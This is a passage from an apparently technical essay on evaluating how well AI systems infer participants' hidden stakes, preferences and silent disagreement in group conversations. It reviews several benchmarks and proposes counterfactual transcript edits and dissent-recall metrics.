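DeepSeek's 64 per cent could mean that it brought out 64 per cent of the preferences and recorded them all correctly, or that it brought out 80 per cent and recorded 80 per cent of those correctly. Longer conversations don't fully explain its lead, since GPT-5.1 averaged 8.9 rounds and DeepSeek 7.3. Qwen3.6-Max averaged only 2.2, so most of the travellers' preferences probably never came up in its conversations.

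A tester could estimate $q$ by searching the transcripts, because the simulated travellers have to copy names from their tables word for word. To measure inference alone, the tester could give every system the same finished transcript. The tables are public, so anyone who reruns the benchmark could also calculate the accuracy for each traveller.

### MIND and the tone rule

*MIND* tests whether agents can infer how willing another party is to give way. GPT-4.1 mini plays two to four travellers, each with a private score from 1 to 10 for how much each preference matters. One traveller makes a proposal, and the others guess how much it matters to the proposer before deciding whether to push, compromise or yield. Across 359 guesses, the average error was 1.27 points, with about 68 per cent within one point of the true score and 90 per cent within two.

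The 90 per cent figure is hard to interpret without a simple baseline. The researchers chose groups with at least three conflicts over preferences scored from 6 to 8, and a reader who always guessed 7 would be within two points of anything from 5 to 9. In one example, a proposer with a score of 5 argues for a restaurant with "reliable quality". Both other agents guess 7, which counts as accurate to within two points. The correlation of 0.69 between guesses and true scores is better evidence, because a reader who always gave the same answer could not produce it.

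But the researchers had told the speakers to use an urgent, uncompromising tone for importance scores of 9 or 10 and a warm, polite one for scores of 4 to 6. The readers' instructions contained much the same rule in reverse. Cheng and colleagues' travellers similarly use phrases such as "absolutely not" for firm preferences and "preferably" for mild ones, and the agent's instructions explain what these phrases mean. Neither design allows for someone like Marta, who has a lot to lose but says "okay, I think". To find out how much the rule helps, a tester could keep the importance scores in the profiles, remove the instructions about tone from both sides, and measure how far accuracy falls.

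MIND's private scores could be used to check whether an AI correctly infers how much a proposal matters to the person making it. They have not yet been used to check inferences about silent members, because the agents had to guess only about the proposer.

### MuPPET and private notes

Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues built 562 workplace group chats for *MuPPET* (2026) to test whether AI assistants keep secrets. In each chat, an assistant speaks for one employee and has private notes about that person. In one example, Daniel has a health condition that makes regular weekend shifts difficult, and a colleague asks his assistant who can take the weekend shift. A good answer would use what the assistant knows about Daniel's availability without mentioning his health. With no added safeguards, GPT-5.5 revealed private information in 49 per cent of chats and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39 per cent.

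A reader of this chat has much the same difficulty with Daniel as with Marta. According to the notes, he has discussed his health with four colleagues, but the chat mentions only his "limited capacity" for weekend shifts. A tester could use the notes to check whether a system infers that weekend work would be a problem for him. The test should not require the system to name the health condition, because the chat is supposed to leave it out. The correct answer is that Daniel has a constraint and the transcript doesn't give the reason.

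The notes would not support a test of how much each person has at stake, because they contain no rankings or weights. Some also contain very little detail. The notes on Daniel's colleague Joann include little more than the facts that she joined a discussion about swapping shifts and could give financial advice at weekends if needed.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each whole chat at once with access to everyone's notes, so a character may react to something that a real colleague wouldn't know. The same model then judged 87 per cent of the chats consistent with the notes shared by the whole team. That check didn't cover whether each character's individual notes influenced what that character said, which a tester would need to know before using those notes as an answer key.

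### Personas that speak too plainly

Language models tend to be more explicit than people. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes people who could consult an AI assistant while playing a board game, and simulated players who did the same. The simulated players were more likely to name exact squares in their questions, even though the researchers had given them 14 examples of how people wrote. For one of their later tests, the researchers went back to messages from real players.

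A keyword search is a simple check for this problem. On CaSiNo's chats between people, it identified priorities barely better than an uninformed guess. If a keyword search does well on a simulated negotiation, the personas are probably stating their preferences too plainly. The tester should also ask people to recover the profiles from a sample of transcripts. If nearly everyone gets nearly everything right, the test is too easy to distinguish a good system from an average one.

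### Profiles that never reach the conversation

A model's output can also fail to match its assigned profile. In *ToMATO*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) had pairs of Llama 3 models role-play characters with assigned personality traits. For four of the five traits, 70 to 80 per cent of the outputs reflected the assigned trait, but conscientiousness came through less well. An answer key based on the assigned traits would therefore often have been wrong about how the characters behaved.

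Shinoda and colleagues instead used the models' private notes as the answer key. Before each message, the model wrote down what its character was thinking or feeling in a note the other model couldn't see. Readers then had to pick the right thought from four options. People chose correctly 87 per cent of the time, but the researchers had already removed questions whose answers the annotators or GPT-4o mini judged invalid. This removes faulty questions, but it may also remove characters who hid their thoughts well, whom a test of stakes most needs to include.

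A tester therefore needs to check separately whether the profile affects the persona's choices and whether it shows in the conversation. For the first check, the tester can privately offer the persona new options after the meeting. If Marta's persona readily accepts a contract requiring her to work late every Friday, the model isn't following her profile, and the tester should discard that run.

For the second check, the tester can run the meeting again with the persona's preference reversed, then show people both transcripts and ask them to match each one to its profile. If they are right only half the time, the persona's messages probably reveal nothing about its preference. A persona that passes the first check but fails the second has a hidden stake. The tester should keep that case and give the AI credit for answering "not enough evidence".

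### What the roles give away

Readers may also guess a profile from the participant's role. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) warns that asking a model to play a typical member of a group can produce a stereotype. In *A Simulation-Based Method for Testing Collaborative Learning Scaffolds Using LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), what simulated students said closely matched roles such as leader and challenger. The study counts this as a success, which it may be for simulating a lesson, but in a test of inference it could let a system answer correctly without learning anything about the individual.

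Cheng and colleagues reduced this risk by starting from profiles of real people who fitted each role. If their simulated grandfathers prefer a slower pace, that may reflect a real difference between older and younger travellers. But the model that wrote the preferences also received a description of how each type of group usually behaves, including who tends to give way.

Their method also deliberately makes some travellers alike. In a couple, one partner usually inherits the other's budget, transport preferences, daily pace and choice of hotel class. An agent that learns the boyfriend's budget and assumes his girlfriend shares it will usually be right, so a test meant to catch systems that attribute one person's views to another would reward that mistake.

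A baseline reader who gets only the question and the participants' roles will show how much can be guessed from those alone. The tester can also shuffle the profiles among the roles in half the groups, so that a grandfather might want nightclubs and a student an early night. A large drop in accuracy in the shuffled groups would suggest that the system relies on stereotypes. For couples, the tester should report accuracy separately on the preferences the partners don't share.

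### Speakers and readers from one model family

DeepSeek-V4-Flash played all the travellers in Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, and its larger relative, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was the best agent. Related models may have learned to use similar phrases for similar preferences, which would make it easier for them to interpret each other's messages. In *ToMATO*, Llama 3 produced the dialogues and Llama 3.1 was the most accurate at interpreting them, scoring 78 per cent. Shinoda and colleagues say comparing Llama models with others on this test is unfair.

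To measure the advantage, a tester can have two model families each play the speakers and each read both sets of transcripts. If $A_{rs}$ is the accuracy of reader $r$ on transcripts from speaker family $s$, the average advantage of reading one's own family is

$$H = \frac{(A_{11} + A_{22}) - (A_{12} + A_{21})}{2}.$$

Suppose the first reader scores 64 per cent on its own family's transcripts and 52 on the other's, while the second scores 38 on its own and 34 on the other's. The advantage is then (64 + 38 − 52 − 34) / 2, or 8 percentage points. The calculation cancels out differences in the readers' general skill and in how easy each family's transcripts are to read.

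Cheng and colleagues didn't run this comparison, so nobody knows how much of DeepSeek's 33-point lead came from its family connection. GPT-5.1 also ran without the reasoning mode that DeepSeek used. The number of questions is probably a bigger factor in the gap with Qwen3.6-Max, which spent few rounds talking to the travellers.

### Exact answers about artificial people

If the checks succeed, the tester has an exact record of what each persona wants, but the conversation may still differ from a human one. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that simulated chats were more repetitive than human chat records, both between speakers and within one speaker's messages. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) describes an experiment by Flamino and colleagues in which people debated with AI agents they couldn't identify as AI, and the agents stayed consistently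 on topic. Ruzzetti and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic chats may lack the noise, ambiguity and drift of real ones.

These differences could raise or lower accuracy. Repetition gives a reader several chances to notice a preference, but it may also make speakers harder to tell apart.

Liu, Khaziev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Individual Personas* that a set of dialogues can contain the wrong proportions of different kinds of people even if each dialogue is believable. For example, it might have too many users who like to explore and too few who are brief. They made simulated conversations with an assistant more like real ones by matching how common each pattern of behaviour was, which reduced the mismatch by 24 per cent compared with the best alternative. If a simulated set of meetings contains too few people like Marta, a system's average accuracy will be higher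 in simulation than in real offices.

A direct test would be to give simulated campers the same priorities as the human players in CaSiNo, then have the same systems infer those priorities from both sets of chats. If the systems scored higher on the simulated chats but ranked in the same order on both, simulations would still be useful for choosing between systems, though not for predicting how accurate a system would be with people.

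Until someone runs that comparison, a failure on a simulated group is more informative than a success. A system that misses a preference a persona has stated plainly will probably miss it when a person only hints at it, but a system that finds the persona's preference may still misread the person.

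## Tests of whether speaking time and order distort the inference

People who talk more also reveal more, which raises their information ceiling. Alsobay et al. point out that when members contribute more often, their private information is more likely to enter the discussion. A correlation between speaking time and accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a system neglects quiet people.

The correlation can also inflate a system's score. If people with a lot to lose usually talk more, a system that always rates the longest speaker's stakes highest will often be right, even if it ignores what anyone said.

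To separate these explanations, the tester needs to change how much someone speaks without changing what that person has at stake. The tester can do this with a *counterfactual transcript*, a copy of a transcript with one feature changed and the participants' stakes held fixed. The system reads both versions. Because they contain the same reasons and hints, a consistent difference between its estimates comes from the edit.

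Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, used a related design on 1,821 Reddit conversations about AI models. GPT-5.2 predicted a user's attitude to a model, from −1 to +1, before and after the researchers rewrote the message the user was about to answer. Paraphrasing that message lowered the average prediction by 0.007, while adding arguments in the model's favour raised it by 0.080. Paraphrasing may still have changed individual predictions, since rises and falls cancel out in an average, so a tester should also count how many estimates changed.

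### Five edits

**Padding** makes a speaker's turns longer without adding anything new. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to add relevant but redundant sentences in the same style. At the dental practice, Tom might explain twice that his squash club meets on Thursdays. The system's estimates for all three people should stay the same. If the estimate for Tom rises, the system is treating length as a sign that he cares. If the estimate for Marta moves towards his view, his extra words are distorting the system's reading of her.

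Padding Tom's turns increases both his word count and his airtime, meaning his share of the conversation. (For spoken conversation, *Time is On My Side* (2025) measures airtime as the fraction of time each person takes.) To separate the effects of the two, the tester can also pad everyone's turns in proportion, which raises word counts but leaves the shares unchanged.

Models may differ in how they react to length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five models compare short answers with padded versions about 2.8 times as long. A score of +1 means always preferring the longer answer, and −1 the shorter one. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. The models were judging answer quality rather than inferring stakes, and all are now old, but the spread is a reason to test each system separately.

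**Shortening** does the reverse. An editor cuts Tom's speech to a quarter of its length but keeps his preference, his reasons and how strongly he put them. His estimated stake should again stay at +3, and a fall would mean the system had been relying on length. This edit is harder to do well, because cuts tend to remove content. When Soumik's models compared complete answers with truncated ones, they correctly chose the complete one 88 to 100 per cent of the time. A tester who accidentally cuts one of Tom's reasons could therefore mistake a justified fall in the estimate for bias.

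**Reordering** works only for statements that don't answer each other, such as a round in which everyone gives an opinion before the discussion starts. Marta's "okay, I think" was a reply to her colleagues and would mean something else if she had spoken first. With three independent statements, three orders are enough to put each person first, second and last once. The estimate of each person's stakes should be the same in all three. If the estimates are higher for people when they speak first, speaking order is affecting the system's inference.

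The evidence on order is mixed. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Olabisi and Agrawal, in which summaries could favour whichever group came first when the tweets were grouped by dialect. But *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no consistent effect of position when GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarised 500 or 1,000 written opinions.

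Smaller models seem to be more sensitive to the order of information. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and varied that document's position. In English, accuracy varied by up to 6.8 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. Accuracy varied less when a model reasoned at length before answering. Order effects are therefore most likely in the small, cheap models a company might choose for routine meeting notes.

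**Swapping names** exchanges "Tom" and "Marta" throughout the transcript, including where other people mention them, while each job title stays with the same lines. Whoever says "I'd have to sort a couple of things out" should get the same estimate under either name. If the estimate changes with the name, the system may be relying on a gender stereotype.

In *Reducing Sensitivity on Speaker Names for Text Generation from Dialogues* (2023), changing one speaker's name could alter a model's summary of a dialogue, and the effect was larger for people who spoke first or more often. A single swap can't show whether the cause is gender or something peculiar to the name "Marta". *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) addresses this problem by using two names for each group. (Changing a speaker's language or dialect is a bigger edit, because it alters the words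 themselves.)

**Changing a status label** might mean adding "joined last month" or "20 years' experience" after a speaker's name. The estimate should stay the same if the label carries no information about the stake, but real job titles often do. A receptionist may have less control over her hours than a dentist who owns the practice. In a game with assigned payoffs, the tester can assign labels at random, so any consistent shift in the estimate means the system is using rank in place of evidence.

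### Calculating the airtime effect

The *airtime effect* is the change in a speaker's estimated stake when an editor pads that speaker's turns. A model can give different answers to the same transcript, so the tester runs each version several times and compares the averages. If $T$ is the original transcript, $T^{+i}$ is the version in which speaker $i$ talks for longer, and $R$ is the number of runs,

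$$A_i = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \hat{s}_i^{(r)}(T^{+i}) - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \hat{s}_i^{(r)}(T).$$

The table gives invented results for the dental practice.

| Version | Tom's estimates | Average | Marta's estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 4, 3, 2, 3 | 3.0 | 1, 0, 1, 2, 1 | 1.0 |
| Tom reworded, same length | 3, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 3.4 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 2 | 1.0 |
| Tom padded to twice the length | 5, 6, 5, 4, 5 | 5.0 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 | 1.6 |

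Tom's airtime effect is +2. The estimates of his stakes within each version have a standard deviation of no more than about 0.7, so the difference between two averages of five estimates has a standard error of at most about 0.45. The effect is more than four times that, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Marta's estimate rose by 0.6 when Tom talked for longer, with a standard error of 0.4, so more runs are needed to tell whether his padding affected her estimate.

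The middle row controls for rewording, because almost any edit can change a model's answer. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text, since larger changes affect the answer more. Rewording alone raised the estimate of Tom's stakes by 0.4 points, which leaves 1.6 points to attribute to the extra length.

Repeated runs are still necessary when a model's temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran the same 150 tasks five times at that setting and treats the variation between runs as the minimum to expect in ordinary use.

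Five runs on one transcript show only how the system responds to one edit of one meeting. To learn whether it generally favours people who talk for longer, the tester needs many groups and several differently worded versions of the padding for each speaker. If padding consistently raised a speaker's inferred stakes, participants could get a planner to give their wishes more weight just by repeating themselves.

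### "Mind or Message?": 160 frozen negotiations

*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed one factor at a time, although speaking time wasn't one of the factors. In each negotiation, two parties played by language models bargained over five issues in a job offer or a supply contract. Each party had a private table that divided 100 points among the issues. The researchers ran each of 40 scenarios four times, for a total of 160 transcripts. They swapped which model played which side, and either told the parties to be honest about their priorities or allowed them to mislead.

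The researchers then froze the transcripts so that later steps could not change what anyone had said. For each of the two parties in each negotiation, they asked a model nine versions of a question about the other side, for a total of 2,880 probes. In the basic version, the model identified the other side's top priority 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

The largest effect came from the reader's own stake. The researchers gave the transcript to a reader who had taken no part in the talks but had a private point table. The reader had to infer one party's priorities, and its own table either matched that party's table or was the inverse of it. The transcript was the same in both versions, so the reader's answers should have been the same too. But accuracy was 66.6 per cent with the matching table and 51.6 per cent with the inverse one, a gap of 15.0 percentage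 points (95 per cent interval 10.9 to 19.1). The reader was partly attributing its own preferences to the other party, which gave the right answer when the two agreed.

Tone had about a third of that effect. A model rewrote one party's messages to sound either assertive or accommodating, while keeping the offers identical. Readers identified the top priority 52.5 per cent of the time in the assertive version and 47.2 per cent in the accommodating one, a difference of 5.3 points (interval 1.9 to 9.1). People who put things gently, as Marta does, may therefore be somewhat harder for such a system to read, even when they make the same demands.

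Accuracy about a party's top priority was 52.8 per cent whether the party was called senior or junior. The label could still have changed individual answers, if it corrected as many as it made wrong. Calling a party senior raised the estimated walk-away point by 1.1 points out of 100, so readers expected a senior negotiator to hold out for slightly more.

A single model answered all the probes, so another model might project its own stake more or less. Li and colleagues don't claim the results extend to groups of three or more, where a reader could confuse one participant's priorities with another's. Still, the projection result matters for any assistant that represents one person in a meeting. A tester can check for projection by giving the assistant the same transcript with different instructions about what its user wants.

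### Speaking order in parliamentary debates

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* examined speaking order in real debates with many speakers. The researchers had five models summarise each of 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches in total. A different model, Qwen3, then read only the summary and reconstructed what the summary attributed to each speaker. The researchers compared each reconstruction with the original speech using BERTScore, which matches words by meaning and scores the match from 0 to 1.

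Scoring each speaker separately reveals errors that barely change an overall score. In a toy debate among three speakers, reversing two people's positions lowered the score for the whole summary only from 0.79 to 0.72, while the average of the individual scores fell from 0.77 to 0.50.

To measure the effect of order, the researchers fitted a curve to these scores. If $x_i$ is how far into the debate a speech came, from 0 to 1, and $\mu_i$ is its expected score,

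$$\log\frac{\mu_i}{1-\mu_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + \beta_2 x_i^2.$$

A negative $\beta_1$ with a positive $\beta_2$ means scores fall and then level off or recover. For Claude Sonnet 4, the published coefficients imply a score of about 0.46 for the first speaker, 0.16 for the speaker two-thirds of the way through, and 0.22 for the last. Claude Haiku 4.5 also favoured early speakers, while the smaller Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late ones and left out many in the middle.

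Only GPT-5 showed no clear dip in the middle, though its scores fell slightly, from about 0.50 for the first speaker to 0.40 for the last.

Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" had no significant effect on the bias in any of them. *Hierarchical summarising* worked better. In this procedure, the model first summarises each speech separately under headings such as position, argument and proposal, and then combines the results. The most effective version added an intermediate step, in which the model pooled all the positions, all the arguments and so on before writing the final summary.

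For Claude Sonnet 4, this version improved scores for later speakers, raising the lowest point on the curve from about 0.16 to 0.25, but it lowered the first speaker's score from 0.46 to 0.38. Without the intermediate step, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured the last speakers even more than when they summarised the whole debate at once.

The researchers didn't shuffle the speeches, so the apparent effect of order could come from differences between the speeches themselves. People who open a parliamentary debate often present a report or speak for a whole party, and their speeches may be easier to summarise. But the curve flattened when the same models summarised the same speeches in a different way, which suggests that much of the bias came from how the models processed the debate.

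This study measured how well summaries represented what people said, not whether a model inferred their stakes. A summary could report a speech perfectly without showing how much the outcome mattered to the speaker. But a planner working only from the summary can't infer much about someone it leaves out, so summarising each person separately before combining the results may be worth testing for stakes too. However, a separate summary of Marta's 13 words would leave out the conversation she was answering.

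### When length and order are real evidence

The main objection to these tests is that a good reader should pay attention to length, repetition and order. Someone who mentions parking three times may care about it more, and someone who speaks first may have come with a grievance. Dissenters in the mock juries tended to talk more than other jurors. *PoSum-Bench* (Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that key information in meetings tends to come at the beginning and end. On this view, a system that raises its estimate of a speaker's stakes when their turns are padded is reasoning sensibly from the evidence it has.

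Fixing the stakes in advance answers part of the objection. Tom filled in his form, or received his payoff table, before anyone edited the transcript, so his stake is +3 in both versions. A system that estimates 3 for one and 5 for the other has become less accurate because of words that contained no new information about him.

However, the system couldn't have known that an editor added those words, and in ordinary meetings people who speak for longer may have more at stake. The tester can find out how much length should count by checking, in unedited discussions with private records, whether people who spoke for longer had more at stake than others who gave similar reasons. If speaking for twice as long went with a stake 0.5 points higher, the 1.6 points that Tom gained from extra length would be about three times as many as he should have gained.

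Redundant sentences like those described earlier often repeat a reason, which is a normal way to show that it is important. Neutral filler, such as "let me just find my notes", is much weaker evidence that someone cares. If both kinds of padding raise the system's estimate of Tom's stakes equally, the system is probably responding to the number of words.

People should also check that each edit preserved the meaning. In Zhang and colleagues' study, three annotators evaluated whether 540 rewritten messages followed the instructions, fitted the conversation and kept to the same topic. For a test of stakes, annotators should also check that the speaker still gives the same reasons and expresses them as strongly. Where possible, Tom can confirm that he could have said the padded version and meant the same thing.

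Annotators may share the bias the tester is trying to measure. If they think the padded Tom cares more and the tester discards every such edit, the only cases left will be those where length doesn't affect people, and it may not affect the system in those cases either. Asking annotators more specific questions helps. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) has a second model check separately whether an edited sentence contains the same facts, applies as broadly and has the same register. Annotators could answer similar questions about each of Tom's sentences, then rate how much he seems to care. If they find no new facts or stronger wording but still rate the padded version higher, the tester should keep the edit and report the change in their ratings next to the change in the system's.

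## Silent disagreement and missed dissent

The five trustees of a village hall discuss raising the hire charge. Four approve. The fifth, who runs a dance class there that barely covers its costs, privately objects but lets the proposal pass. A system that reports unanimous approval is right about four of the five trustees, so its accuracy is 80 per cent, but its dissent recall is zero because it missed the only trustee who disagreed.

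Let $D$ be the set of participants who privately disagreed, and $\hat{D}$ the set whom the system identifies as disagreeing. Then

$$\text{dissent recall} = \frac{|D \cap \hat{D}|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{dissent precision} = \frac{|D \cap \hat{D}|}{|\hat{D}|}.$$

A tester needs both precision and recall, because a system can get perfect recall by marking everyone as opposed. In the village hall, that system's precision would be 20 per cent. Suppose a more careful system marks 50 people as opposed over 100 such meetings and is right about 30 of them. Its recall is 30 per cent and its precision is 60 per cent. Its accuracy is 82 per cent, only 2 points higher than that of the system that always reports unanimity, so accuracy barely reflects the improvement.

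Recall is undefined for a meeting in which nobody disagreed, so the tester should calculate it across the dissenters from many meetings. Unanimous meetings still belong in the test, because any dissent the system reports there is false and lowers its precision. The tester also has to decide how strong a disagreement must be to count. If any rating below zero counts, missing someone at −1 lowers recall as much as missing Marta at −9, so it helps to report recall separately for strong objections.

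Any measure of agreement also needs a rule for counting people who say nothing. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, analysed 100 online groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message. The share of groups that ended in full agreement was 24 per cent if silent members are counted by the last answer the software recorded for them, and 57 per cent if they are left out. Neither rule shows what the silent members thought by the end, which is a reason to ask everyone for a new private answer after the discussion.

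### Which misses are the reader's fault

A system can miss four kinds of disagreement, and it is more at fault for missing some than others. The table uses different versions of the dental practice meeting.

| Disagreement | Example | What a fair test expects |
|---|---|---|
| Voiced but overlooked | Marta says she can't work Fridays, and the summary leaves it out | The reader should find it |
| Hinted at | Marta says she would "have to sort a couple of things out" | The reader should find it about as often as skilled people do, or report that her view is unclear |
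| Withheld | Marta says only "Fine" | The reader may miss the objection but shouldn't claim that she is happy |
| Unnoticed by anyone | All three agree to start "after the holidays", but Tom means July and Marta means September | A reader with only the transcript may miss it, but one that can ask questions should check |

The tester can sort real cases by showing the transcripts to people who don't know the participants' private answers, so that hindsight doesn't bias their reading. If most of them notice an objection, the participant voiced it. If only a few do, the participant probably hinted at it, and if none do, the participant probably withheld it.

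The tester can then report recall separately for voiced and withheld objections. Low recall on voiced objections is a fault in the system, but when objections are withheld, it mostly reflects the limit on what can be inferred from the dialogue, as it does for people in deliberating groups who never mention their preference.

A simple private form doesn't reveal disagreement that nobody has noticed. Tom and Marta would both tick "agree" next to "start after the holidays". The tester has to ask each of them what they think they agreed to.

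### Opinions that summaries under-represented

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the participants who felt that their view was unusual had all written down their opinions, so the models' input included the disagreement that the summaries under-represented. A small model trained on human ratings scored how well each summary captured each opinion, from 0 to 1. These participants' opinions scored up to 0.08 lower than everyone else's on a question about tariffs, and about 0.02 lower on a question about how AI had changed people's lives.

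As a control, the researchers also split the opinions at random into two groups, one of them small. The gap between these groups was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the minority group doesn't explain the result. In the main benchmark, the best and worst of 18 models differed by no more than about 0.1 in how well they represented opinions, so on tariffs the disadvantage for people who felt they were in the minority could be nearly as large as that difference.

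The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with rare content, such as one that linked tariffs to conversations about race. Of the people who either held these rare opinions or identified themselves as minorities, fewer than 10 per cent did both. Summaries represented the rare opinions less well too, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Some self-identified minorities held ordinary views but expressed them uncertainly, and models may have passed over them for that reason. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* therefore gives evidence of two problems, neglect of tentative writers and neglect of rare ideas.

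The trained judge's scores correlated at only about 0.48 with people's ratings. That is enough to compare averages over hundreds of opinions, but not to decide whether a summary misrepresented one person. For dissent recall, comparing each person's private answer with the rest of the group's is safer than asking who feels different.

### Objections that stay private

Simulated groups make it easy to compare what participants say in public with what they report in private. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) used them to study *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but go along with it because each thinks the others support it. Each group had 20 language-model agents discussing a policy, such as a full-time return to the office. The researcher gave 16 of them private reasons to oppose it and told them they wanted to fit in.

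Across eight models, between 64 and 94 per cent of the opponents who spoke made no public objection. The range was still 52 to 92 per cent without the instruction to fit in and the claim that others supported the policy. These figures include opponents who made neutral remarks as well as those who falsely expressed support. A reader who counted everyone who did not openly object as a supporter would have had low dissent recall in most of these groups, even though 80 per cent of the members were opposed.

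*Believed but Not Said* (2026) found a similar gap for factual beliefs. Some agents in a discussion pushed a false claim, and the researchers privately questioned the others before and after they spoke. The others endorsed the claim in 19.7 per cent of their turns but gave the false answer privately in 51.6 per cent. One agent, Grace, privately accepted the wrong birthplace for a painter, but in the chat she only asked about the discrepancy. Someone counting only public endorsements would have found about a third of the turns in which an agent privately held the false belief.

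These experiments show that a transcript can hide most of a group's private views, but they don't show how often this happens in an office. The design of a simulation can also produce too much agreement. Shao gave language-model agents the starting answers of the people in the puzzle groups. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had posted, 51 per cent reached full agreement, compared with 85 or 96 per cent of the simulated versions, depending on whether the model used its reasoning mode. Those simulations had too little remaining disagreement to test dissent recall realistically.

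### Disagreement that nobody has noticed

*Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging a program. The engineer agrees. The lead means an old version of the software, based on the programming language Lua, but the engineer spends the week learning the modern PyTorch. Neither is hiding anything, and the transcript shows no hesitation.

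To create ground truth for such cases, the researchers had GPT-5.4 specify the disagreements before writing each dialogue. The model invented pairs of colleagues with private goals and unstated assumptions, listed the points on which they differed, and wrote a conversation in which neither openly debated those points. The test set has 300 of these dialogues, in fields such as medicine, law and software. Only about a quarter of the disagreements came from a word with two meanings. Others concerned matters such as the standard for success or how to carry out a task.

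The researchers compared two ways of finding the planted points. In the direct method, a model read the transcript and listed the hidden disagreements. In the other, the model wrote multiple-choice questions, and Gemini 3 Flash answered them separately as each participant, using that participant's private information. If the two participants' answers differed, the question had exposed a possible disagreement. GPT-5.4 then rejected questions that were badly worded, repeated an earlier one or concerned something the pair had openly debated.

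For the question method, precision is the share of questions that exposed a planted disagreement, leaving out questions that exposed a genuine but unplanted one. Recall is the share of planted disagreements that the questions exposed. $F_1$ combines the two as before and is high only if both are high. The table gives GPT-5.4's results, each averaged over the dialogues.

| Method | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
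|---|---|---|---|
| Listing disagreements from the transcript | 29.6 | 36.1 | 32.2 |
| Asking the participants questions | 44.7 | 57.7 | 49.5 |
| Asking questions after seeing the participants' private information | 85.3 | 83.9 | 84.4 |

All nine models tested did better with questions, by 5.7 to 17.9 points. The participants' answers supplied information that the transcripts lacked, so the gains don't mean that the models read the transcripts better. The last row suggests that missing information limited GPT-5.4 more than poor reasoning did.

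$F_1$ also differs from dissent recall because a question earns credit if it splits the participants, even if the model has not inferred who holds which view. To test inference about individuals, the tester could make the model predict each participant's answer before seeing it.

It is hard to choose questions that expose a silent disagreement. In one example, a product manager and a data scientist agree to check a change against "the last two weeks" of data. She means the two weeks in which the data were processed, and he means the latest complete two weeks of transactions. GPT-5.4 asked the pair 12 questions, half of which they answered identically, and exposed none of the four planted disagreements. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for this task asked five questions and exposed all four, including the one about the dates. But over the whole test set, the trained model's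 $F_1$ was 51.8, not clearly better than GPT-5.4's.

Liu and colleagues then tried the method on 18 real working meetings with 43 participants. Three models wrote questions from each transcript, and the participants answered without seeing each other's answers or knowing which model wrote each question. The participants then marked whether each question that had split them showed a genuine disagreement that the meeting hadn't resolved. The trained model found 2.89 confirmed disagreements per meeting, and GPT-5.4 found 1.89.

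A disagreement counted as confirmed if at least one participant called it genuine. The trained model's figure falls to 1.89 if a majority had to call it genuine, and to 1.22 if everyone did. The looser rule is reasonable because the person with the unusual interpretation may be the only one who recognises the problem. But a question can create a disagreement by making people choose between options they had never considered. A tester could check for this by asking some participants the same question twice in different words. If one person's two answers differ almost as often as two people's answers do, many of the disagreements are probably noise.

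The participants were colleagues working on research and software, and only eight of the meetings had more than two people. The study also counted disagreements without measuring how much was at stake, so a misunderstanding about a file format would count the same as one that threatens someone's custody arrangement.

### Misjudging what the others think

People can also go along with a majority that doesn't exist. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) introduces PHANTOM-BENCH, which tests whether language models do this. Each of its 480 scenarios asks four copies of a model whether to approve something, block it or send it for review. In one, a bank is considering a $5 million transfer through several new, anonymous digital wallets, and the right answer is to send it for review.

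The main test has three steps.

1. Each copy decides alone.
2. Each copy reads comments attributed to the others, makes a public decision and estimates what the others privately decided. The comments hint at a wrong answer without stating anyone's decision. In the bank scenario, one points out that the client's paperwork is complete.
3. Each copy sees the others' actual private decisions and decides again.

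The *perceived-belief error* is the share of estimates in step 2 that differ from the private majority among the other three copies. It ranged from 55.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B to 77.1 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Random guessing among three options would be wrong 67 per cent of the time, and five of the nine models did worse than that. (None of the strongest models of late 2026 took part.)

These rates look worse than they are, because the benchmark's designers, not the copies, wrote the comments, and they did so to suggest a wrong answer. A copy that ignored the comments and assumed the others had decided as it did would probably have been right much more often, since all were the same model with the same facts. The error rate therefore measures how easily misleading remarks fool a model, and is weak evidence of how well the model would interpret colleagues' genuine remarks.

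Two control conditions help separate conformity from misreading. In one, the comments are neutral, so any wrong answers reflect the model's ordinary mistakes or the effect of extra text. In the other, the model is told that a majority supports the wrong answer. Because it doesn't have to infer what the others want, moving towards that answer suggests conformity.

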